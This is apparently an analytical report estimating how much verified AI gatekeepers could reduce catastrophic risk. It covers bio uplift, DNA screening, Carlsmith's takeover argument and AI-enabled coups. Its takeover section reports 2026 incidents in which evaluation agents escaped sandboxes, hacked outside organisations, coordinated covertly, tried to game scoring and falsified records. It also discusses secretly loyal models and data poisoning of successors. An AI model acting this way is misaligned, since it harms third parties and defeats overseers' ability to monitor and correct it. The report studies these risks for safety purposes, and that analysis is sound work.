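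Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the trial participants' chats and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many failed one task because they started with the wrong materials or method. Many people had taken the trial as evidence that practical skill, which nobody can learn from text, protects the world from amateurs, but a person can work out the right materials for this task at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing correctly, although many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the practical part with the right materials and method, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

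The 29 may have been the more able participants, so 41% probably overstates what the others would have achieved with better advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. The null result from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, whose warnings about practical skill are based on experience and don't replace a new trial.

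Chatbots already help novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, because 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers.

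Trials with newer models have so far tested plans on paper. In an Anthropic study, people had up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's new model helps a novice plan more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Reflection warns that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials, but nobody appears to have published a randomised one with a 2026 model.

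### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic publishes a judgement on whether each major model meets either of two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons.

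In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it fell short of CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", about Mythos 5.1 in September.

Anthropic had already reworded the second threshold, CB-2, before it made these judgements. The old wording described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which summarises the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Under the old wording, it would have had more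 difficulty explaining why a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers was below the threshold. In an outside review of the September decision, MCNAIR noted that the decision depends heavily on human-intensive evaluations, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

CB-1 is consistent with the trial results because Anthropic's planning study measured the quality of a plan, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could carry one out. Some of the people now asking for help are not beginners. Anthropic blocked several attempts by scientists in 2026, Último Segundo reports, and some of the suspicious requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told the *Times* that the net effect of chatbots on biological risk was still "relatively limited". According to the analysis,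 the greater danger comes from newer models trained directly on biological data such as DNA.

### How a DNA company checks an order

Screening by DNA companies is the closest thing biology has to a gatekeeper. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Companies began doing this voluntarily in the 2000s.

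The comparison depends on resemblance, which AI can undermine. In October 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that some proteins redesigned with AI could get past the software that companies use to screen orders. They worked entirely on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the makers of the software had shipped fixes before the paper appeared. One advantage of checking orders at the supplier is that a few software updates improved screening for many companies at once. However, the fix came only because well-meaning researchers looked for the gap first.

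American regulators planned to require companies, starting in October 2026, to flag DNA sequences by what they do instead of by their resemblance to sequences on a list. Less than two weeks before the deadline, the government had not issued the promised guidance, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

A mathematical proof could strengthen some parts of this check much more than others. Engineers could prove that no order leaves the building and no machine starts printing until the screening software has approved the job, or that nobody can alter the record of a refusal. These are statements about computers, like the proof about a firewall. No proof can establish what a customer intends, and nobody can yet prove that a sequence is harmless. Without a proof of harmlessness, a conservative gatekeeper would have to approve only sequences with good evidence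 of safety, and would refuse a lot of legitimate research.

Ordinary screening, which relies on a database search, already stops many dangerous orders. If it would stop 70 of 100 and verified screening would stop 80, verification stops only 10 more. For this pathway, the *e* in the formula for risk removed must therefore count only what verification adds.

### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy to replace a framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, explains the main rules:

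- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions.
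- Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It calls for "verified" screeners, but in a weaker sense than in verified AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for the screeners and test them, including with simulated attacks, but the policy doesn't require mathematical proof.

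The obligation applies to recipients of federal money. A private laboratory can still buy from a company that doesn't screen, which saves that company the cost of screening. Two bills in Congress would close this gap. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes one of them, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. That bill would have the Commerce Department require all gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

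Britain has relied on voluntary screening guidance for companies, published in October 2024. The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would make screening mandatory, but it needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to follow them to sell to American customers.

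### One supplier or a hundred laboratories

Suppose a country installs verified AI in every licensed laboratory that handles dangerous organisms. Robots perform only approved experiments, freezers open only for authorised staff, and every command comes with a proof that it follows these rules. This wouldn't stop a man with a grudge who works in a rented garage. It also wouldn't stop a state with a secret weapons programme, because the state owns the laboratory and can leave out the verified AI or write its own specification. The Soviet Union ran such a programme for nearly two decades after signing the treaty that banned biological weapons.

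Rules for institutions have the same limit. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 American policy on high-risk research holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing dangerous work. But American authorities have found some unlicensed laboratories only by accident, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

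Verified AI would still help protect a licensed laboratory against misuse by its own staff, as well as against accidents. In 2001, letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them using material from that laboratory, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone didn't settle where the material came from. A gatekeeper controlling access to the laboratory's stores might have made such a theft harder, if its specification had covered small quantities and trusted staff.

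A check at a supplier has much wider reach than a proof at a laboratory, because it applies to all the supplier's customers, while the proof protects only against misuse of that laboratory. In an invented example, 5 of 100 attempts to make a weapon use a licensed laboratory and 60 involve an order to a commercial supplier. Verified AI in every licensed laboratory could affect only the 5, while a check at every supplier could affect the 60, including any made in garages.

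Cloud laboratories deserve the same attention, because they could provide the practical skill that the participants in the 2025 trial lacked. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram, Hindustan Times reports. People still had to keep the laboratory running. If automation improves, beginners could rent such laboratories to run experiments they can't do themselves.

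The operator of such a laboratory is well placed to verify it. The operator knows every instrument and every item in the stores, so its gatekeeper could reject any instruction that uses an unapproved material or operation. But the operator sees only its own part of a project, and each part might look innocent. RAND's analysts recommend pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, since a pattern may be visible only in the combined signs.

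### Are suppliers a real bottleneck?

Supporters of screening DNA orders point out that a digital design can't infect anyone until somebody builds it, and that fairly few companies make DNA to order. Mandatory screening also has unusual political support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it in June 2026, together with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Screening places little burden on legitimate customers, and a refused order can alert the police to a plot they would otherwise have missed.

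*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, a company picked at random would catch a dangerous order about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knew which companies to avoid would be caught much less often, so another goal is for disclosures to leave enough uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through. This goal may matter more than the last few percentage points of coverage, because it directly addresses the risk that attackers will switch to those suppliers.

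Sceptics reply that most of the world's DNA-synthesis suppliers are outside any one country's rules. By ChinaTalk's count, about 34% are in China. That share is a rough guide because it ignores company size, but an attacker needs only one order, so a single lax supplier can give any attacker a way around the rules.

The limits of the American policy illustrate the other objections. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the policy doesn't cover the many ways of altering organisms without ordering new DNA, or the benchtop machines already in use, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. Endy welcomes the move from voluntary screening to a checked requirement but doubts that NIST will have the money for its new duties. A general-purpose AI can also help an attacker get past screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*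 cites tests in which AI agents outperformed the median human expert at several relevant computer tasks, including one on evading screening.

The disagreement is about who the attacker is. Good screening by suppliers seriously hinders someone who depends on buying ready-made materials, has little money and doesn't understand the alternatives, but it barely slows a team that can make its own. RAND's analysts reached a similar conclusion after sorting attackers into six profiles. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, ScholarPeer reports, while governments mostly have to deter a state programme because they can't block it. Several of RAND's nine proposed defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Steph Guerra, who led the report, told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds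 in biology, so there may be time to build some of these defences.

### Values for novices and for well-resourced groups

No dataset records how often would-be attackers order from a commercial supplier, so these values are judgements.

| Attackers | *s*, low | *s*, high | *d*, low | *d*, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices and small groups | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Well-resourced groups and states | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

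For novices, *s* takes its low value if regulators designate only DNA companies and licensed laboratories, and most attempts avoid both by using natural sources, older machines or materials from other people. It takes its high value if regulators also designate cloud and contract laboratories, makers of benchtop machines and other suppliers of biological materials. Displacement is low if nearly every supplier in the world screens, refusals are reported to the police and the attacker understands only one route. It rises to 0.7 if about a third of suppliers remain outside the rules and a chatbot can help the attacker look for another route.

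The well-resourced category includes wealthy extremist groups as well as states. The low value of *s* assumes that the category is mainly state programmes with their own equipment, whose risk passes through high-stakes deployments only when they occasionally buy from abroad. A value of 0.4 assumes that many of the attackers are private groups that buy commercially or recruit someone inside a licensed laboratory. Even then, most attackers refused by a supplier could pay for another route, so *d* doesn't fall below 0.6.

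With the most favourable pair of values, checks could prevent up to 64% of the novices' share of the pathway (0.8 × 0.8), before incomplete adoption and screening errors reduce it. The least favourable pair gives 9%. For well-resourced groups, the range is 0.25% to 16%. An attack on the scale that RAND studied probably takes more skill than a novice has even with current AI, so the estimates for well-resourced groups deserve more weight the larger the attack.

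## Takeover by general-purpose AI agents

In a takeover, AI systems pursue a harmful goal themselves, instead of helping a person, such as a terrorist, whom the police can arrest. They gather money, computers, influence or weapons until people can no longer overrule them. The median respondent to the 2020 survey of safety researchers gave this pathway half of the probability of existential catastrophe. In an estimate that counts only the largest events, a small change in this pathway's *s* can therefore change the result more than everything verified AI achieves on power grids.

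### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into steps and gave each a probability. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.

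Such a system has a reason to seek power whatever its goal is, because money and computers help with most goals and being switched off helps with almost none. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but, unlike a system that seeks power, does not work against the people trying to contain it.

His premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

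1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
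6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

The first four probabilities multiply to 13.5%. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which implies roughly 37% for the last two premises together. For a reader who now considers the first two premises settled, his original numbers give close to 10%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He called the estimates highly unstable and noted that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

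These are probabilities that a takeover happens. The direct share depends on where it happens, so the argument has to be split by which computers each step runs on.

| Step | Where the computation runs | Is a grid, laboratory, bank or army involved? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a capable agent with unintended goals | The developer's own or rented data centres | No |
| The developer tests the agent and uses it for research | Internal clusters, and test environments that partner firms may run | No |
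| The developer releases it, or someone publishes or steals its weights | Cloud services, customers' machines, or anyone's hardware | Only where such an operator is the customer |
| The agent gains power | Rented or hijacked servers, and other organisations' networks | Possibly, as passage or target |
| People fail to correct it | Copies on an unknown number of machines | Only if the copies run there or depend on it |

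Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it. Correction gets much harder in the last two steps. Carlsmith gives an easy case, in which a laboratory notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, and a hard case, in which an AI has already copied itself onto computers nobody can list.

Carlsmith's fourth premise is about deployed systems, because deployment gives an AI ways to affect the world. But by 2026, agents already had ways to do this before any release.

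### Five intrusions from inside AI developers

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The company had reduced the agents' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and then gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

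Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found the codes anyway but expected the scoring program to reject them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they were trying to fool, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

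A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicine as part of an internal test.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation during a hacking exercise (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm running the test environments.

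| Incident, 2026 | Where the agent ran | What it reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's internal evaluations | Hugging Face's servers, a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, and an OpenAI research cluster | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July |
| Medicare portal, June | An internal OpenAI evaluation | Internal files and settings, and unpublished statistics | OpenAI, in a review of old runs, by 12 August |
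| Claude Opus 4.7 | Irregular's test environment | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of its production data | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Irregular's test environment | 15 computers that ran its malicious software package, and a security company's credentials | The package registry's automated checks removed the package, and Anthropic traced it in July |
| An unreleased Anthropic model | Irregular's test environment | One company's web application | Anthropic, in its July review |

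None of the five intrusions started in or passed through a power grid, laboratory, bank or army. At most two of the five targets could count as high-stakes settings, depending on how widely regulators draw the list. Hugging Face might count if the list includes software that other sectors depend on, and the Medicare portal might count because it belongs to a government agency, though it only publishes statistics. A verified AI would not have made either victim safer, because neither intrusion involved an AI that the victim ran.

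If regulators designated AI developers' own test environments, and the rule also covered contractors such as Irregular, a designated deployment would be the source in all five cases instead of none.

The last column matters for Carlsmith's fifth premise because people can't correct a problem they haven't noticed. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic found its earliest case about three months after it happened. The operators of the Medicare portal didn't hear about their intrusion for almost as long. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the intrusion to 19 June and OpenAI's first message to the government to 10 September. OpenAI sent the message to a public inbox for security tips, where staff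 found it almost 36 hours later.

OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report as an account of several missed signals. Among the victims, Hugging Face found its intruders before OpenAI did, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

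### What a handful of test incidents can show

In 2021 Carlsmith listed behaviours that should alarm people if early agents showed them, including breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and manipulating their reward signals. The OpenAI agents did the first two and tried hard to do the third. METR also found that they had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. This is strong evidence that some current models will do such things when safeguards are weak and they can't solve their task.

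The evidence about goals is weaker. The agents wanted to pass a test, and an agent that only wants to pass a test has no use for power once the test is over. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and regards its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. OpenAI's account is more worrying. Some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. Carlsmith predicts this behavior, but an agent with a lasting goal would not stop when the evaluation ended.

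The incidents are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but these runs were exercises in which the models were instructed to break into something and Anthropic had removed the monitoring it uses for customers. Both companies maintain that their normal safeguards would have caught the behaviour, OpenAI in a section heading of its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They may be right, but those safeguards were not running during the incidents.

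The cases also do not settle how well models understand their own situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument and adds the precondition that some systems know whether they are in training or in use.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The unreleased model worked out that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents are not an experiment.

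The absence of banks and laboratories from the table is also weak reassurance, because four of the five incidents came from hacking tests, where an agent searching for a hidden code has reason to break into computers but not to order DNA. A system trying to outlast its developers might need things that no benchmark rewards it for getting. The five incidents are only a sample. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

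Outsiders have seen only part of even the best-documented case. METR looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July and had to rely on AI tools, which it says are often unreliable, for much of the reading. The later break-in at OpenAI's own cluster was outside METR's remit, so the only public account of it is OpenAI's.

People did correct all five failures. OpenAI stopped the evaluations and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written before the summer, judged that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Carlsmith expected people to contain many early failures of this kind. He worried about what comes afterwards, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts its overseers would detect. If there were fewer visible incidents in 2027, outsiders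 would struggle to tell whether the training had worked or the agents had become more careful.

### Does a takeover have to pass through a factory or a laboratory?

An AI system that wants to rule without people eventually needs another way to generate electricity, make chips and replace broken servers. Carlsmith points out that chip factories cost billions of dollars, that much of science needs laboratories and physical experiments, and that large building projects are hard to hide. If the system wants to get rid of people rather than wait until it no longer needs them, it needs a pathogen, weapons or control over food, water and energy. On this view, a takeover has to go through a few guarded places, and a gatekeeper at each of them could refuse access.

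The opposing view is that an AI can gain a great deal of power without doing anything a gatekeeper would refuse. Suppose an agent on rented servers runs an online accounting business. It does good work at low prices, rents more servers with the profits, hires people who never learn that their employer is an AI, and pays for political campaigns that oppose limits on AI companies. The bank's verified payment system approves every payment because each comes from an account with enough money. Carlsmith himself accepts that an AI's main route to power could be largely peaceful, such as selling useful goods and services.

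A takeover could also come from many competing AI systems with different goals, each gaining control of a little more of the economy until people no longer had a say in anything important. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have no power relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules them.

The disagreement depends partly on how much physical work machines will be doing by then. Carlsmith expects that an AI could control automated factories, laboratories and grids much more easily than ones that need human workers. As automation spreads, a takeover would be more likely to run through designated deployments, which raises *s*. But a gatekeeper can block only what its specification forbids. In a factory, it might guarantee that no robot arm moves while a technician is within reach, without checking who ordered the drones being built or why. A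 grid controller proven to keep voltage within its limits would still supply a hostile data centre. So *e* can stay low even where *s* is high.

Checks on weapons and pathogens forbid the harmful act itself, and they are the best case for verified AI on this pathway. But they come late. By the time an AI orders DNA or tries to command a weapon, it may already have money, copies and human helpers to look for another supplier. Refusals can still deter an AI in a way they don't deter most criminals. If its plan depends on staying unnoticed, one refused order that starts an investigation could ruin the plan, so a few reliable checks might deter attempts that they could not block.

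### AI inside AI developers

Developers run large numbers of general-purpose agents inside their own systems. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them for the ExploitGym experiments alone. According to Information Age, the review that uncovered the Medicare intrusion included billions of evaluation and training runs. Carlsmith thought using AI to develop better AI was particularly dangerous because abilities could then grow too fast for people to learn from early failures, though he left open how likely that was.

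An agent that does research for an AI developer needs more sensitive access than one taking a test. It might write the code that trains its successor, choose the training data and run experiments on the developer's largest clusters. If such an agent had an unintended goal and slipped examples into the data that gave the next model the same goal, these first steps of a takeover would look like ordinary work. The takeover would not involve a bank, power grid or laboratory until long after the developer had released the new model.

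Carlsmith notes that an AI trying to improve itself may need a great deal of computing power, since training a frontier model is expensive. A rogue copy on a few hijacked servers could run, and perhaps earn money, but it could not train a better version of itself. Few data centres could do that training, and most of them belong to large technology companies.

### Designating the developers themselves

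Regulators could respond by adding AI developers' own systems to the list of high-stakes settings, including training clusters, test environments and the agents that do internal research. Far fewer companies train frontier models than synthesise DNA or run power networks, so inspectors would know where to go. The rule would raise *s* sharply, but what it achieved would depend on what developers then had to prove. The 2026 incidents are good illustrations of how the possible requirements differ.

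Requiring a proof about the network would have been enough to prevent Anthropic's three cases. A gatekeeper that starts a test only with a certificate that every connection to the internet is closed would have blocked all six runs. Anthropic acknowledges that ordinary validation of the connections could also have prevented them, so *e*, which counts only what a proof adds, does not include all of that benefit.

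Preventing the Hugging Face attack would have required a much larger proof. OpenAI had cut the test machines off from the internet, but the machines still relied on shared internal services, including software from other companies, so the proof would have had to cover those services too. Engineers did not write such software with proofs in mind, and even the small seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years to verify. If AI can write the proofs, as ARIA hopes, verifying this software becomes a question of money.

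The Medicare case is different because the agent's task was to find information online, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and a closed network would have made that impossible. A gatekeeper would have had to decide whether each request the agent sent to a website was a normal query or an intrusion. Its world model would have had to describe websites its designers had never seen, and its specification would have had to define harm for anything a person might do on the internet, so the proof would have been about general-purpose reasoning.

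Most of the work that makes AI valuable to its developers resembles the Medicare task more than a sealed test. A research agent produces code that people run and advice that they follow, and both leave the sealed environment even if the network is perfect. The theorem in *Pandora's Toolbox* applies fully here because the agent may write any code. A gatekeeper that refused everything without a proof of safety would refuse most research.

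Designating the developers would also require verified AI to compete with general-purpose systems at general-purpose tasks. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment tax" for the extra expense or lost capability that comes with a safe method. He argues that, without strong coordination, a developer that accepts this disadvantage falls behind one that doesn't. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A rule that binds only the current leaders would then become ineffective within a few years.

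A narrower version of the proposal avoids these objections. Regulators could require proofs only for containment, covering network connections, access to weights and the approval of large training runs, and leave the agents' reasoning to testing and monitoring. That would make it harder for an agent to copy itself out of a developer's systems, but would not stop it from corrupting its successor or misbehaving after release.

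### What anyone can prove about a large model

The alternative to checking an agent's surroundings is to prove something about the model itself. Carlsmith's argument shows why such a proof would be very valuable. Good behaviour in tests does not establish how a system will behave on untested inputs, especially if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a proof can cover every input of a given kind.

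In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small neural networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so in the worst cases every known method can take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Later tools can handle some networks with millions of weights, but usually to prove a modest property, such as that small changes to an image's pixels will not change its label.

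Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, some 75 million times as many as one of the aircraft networks.

Verification work on transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, has stayed at a very small scale. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They could shorten the proofs only by working out how each network found its answer. Small errors that they could not explain added up and weakened the result. A model that writes software contains far more internal structure, and most of it is still unexplained.

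Better methods might close part of that size gap, but defining dangerous behavior is also an obstacle. An aircraft network's task has a handful of inputs, such as distance, angle and speed, and an engineer can write down which advice would be dangerous. For a general-purpose agent, there is no accepted formal definition of seeking power. An agent that rents a server may be doing its job or preparing to copy itself, depending on what it plans to do later. Even a perfect proof about a model's outputs would not show that the agent is safe without a world model of what people and computers do with those outputs.

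A gatekeeper avoids the difficulty of verifying a large network because it checks each action instead of the model. For a research agent, though, the specification and world model that the gatekeeper needs are also hard to produce. Progress in proving facts about large networks would therefore help less than it seems unless someone also learns to specify what a general-purpose agent must not do.

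### Values for the narrow and the wide definition

The narrow definition covers power grids, laboratories, drug plants, payment systems, transport and the armed forces. The wide definition adds the systems AI developers use to train, test and use their models. No data exist for either definition, so the values are judgements.

| Definition | *s*, low | *s*, high | *d*, low | *d*, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
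| Narrow | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Wide | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Under the narrow definition, displacement is lowest if a refused order quickly leads to an investigation, and highest if the AI already has copies and money in many countries. Under the wide definition, displacement depends mainly on how many capable developers stay outside the rule.

With complete adoption, the most favourable wide values give 0.9 × 0.7, or 63% of the pathway, before multiplying by *e*. For containment alone, *e* might reach only 0.2, because much of the danger would leave a developer through its products and research. That gives about 13%. For proofs about how a general-purpose agent reasons, *e* is currently close to zero.

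For the narrow definition, *s* is 0.05 if we assume that persuasion, copying and ordinary commerce are usually enough for a takeover, so the AI agents seldom have to issue a command or place an order that a gatekeeper would see. The high value of 0.4 applies if we assume that in many takeovers the agents need a pathogen, a weapon or direct control of automated infrastructure before people lose the ability to resist.

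For the wide definition, the low value of 0.5 applies if the rule covers only what happens inside the leading developers. The other half of the risk then comes from models that behave well until a customer runs them, from published or stolen weights, and from developers in countries without the rule. A value of 0.9 applies if the rule covers every developer capable of training a dangerous model and forbids them to release a model without the required proof.

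## War and seizure of power through military and state systems

People can also seize power with AI that does exactly what they ask. A president who refuses to leave office has always needed soldiers to surround the parliament, police to make arrests and officials to keep the ministries running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that did these jobs would remove that obstacle. Regulators could designate its use in armed forces, police forces and ministries as high-stakes, so much of this risk may pass through designated deployments. But proving that an army's AI will obey orders would also help a dictator who controls the army.

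### When soldiers refuse

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the building. They didn't, and 190 lawmakers voted that night to end martial law. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards.

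Suppose a president's plan to seize power needs all five units stationed near the capital, and each commander, deciding alone, has a 60% chance of obeying. The chance that all five obey is about 8% (0.6⁵). If a single program that obeys the president replaces the commanders, the chance rises to nearly 100%. Real officers watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but the president still can't be sure they will all obey.

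*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy. It describes three routes, which involve the state's own systems to different degrees.

| Route | Who controls the decisive AI | Role of military, police or government deployments | What a proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
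| AI openly loyal to one leader | The leader, through the state's own systems | Source | Refusal of the leader's unlawful orders |
| Hidden loyalties | Whoever secretly trained the AI that the state uses | Source | Every action the AI takes, whomever it serves |
| Exclusive access to strong AI | A few people in an AI company or government | Often target, sometimes passage | Who may use the AI, and for what |

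A leader who wants AI that is loyal to him can install it openly, because each step of replacing staff with it can look like modernisation. He may not have to automate much, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

An executive or engineer at an AI developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to him. Military robots built on that model could pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army relies on them. A gatekeeper on each robot could reject forbidden commands even if nobody had detected the hidden loyalty. This is the best case for verified AI on this pathway, provided that the same person did not also supply the gatekeeper.

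A few people with exclusive access to an AI far stronger than anyone else's could use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. They might hack the army's systems, build their own weapons, or win an election and then weaken the courts by legal means. The risk passes through state systems only if the plan still needs soldiers, police or officials to carry out orders.

The Delphi participants put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation by 2030 at 18%, but that estimate doesn't show how often armed forces or police would be the means.

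### One command system, two specifications

Suppose a verified command system controls 2,000 armed drones and ground robots in a country's capital. A gatekeeper on each machine rejects any order without a certificate. The president has lost an election, and the day before the handover he orders the machines to surround parliament and keep its members out.

Under a lawful specification, the machines might follow these rules:

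- They accept the president's orders only until the end of his term, on a date signed by the electoral commission.
- They never enter or block parliament, a court or a vote-counting centre without the consent of the head of that institution.
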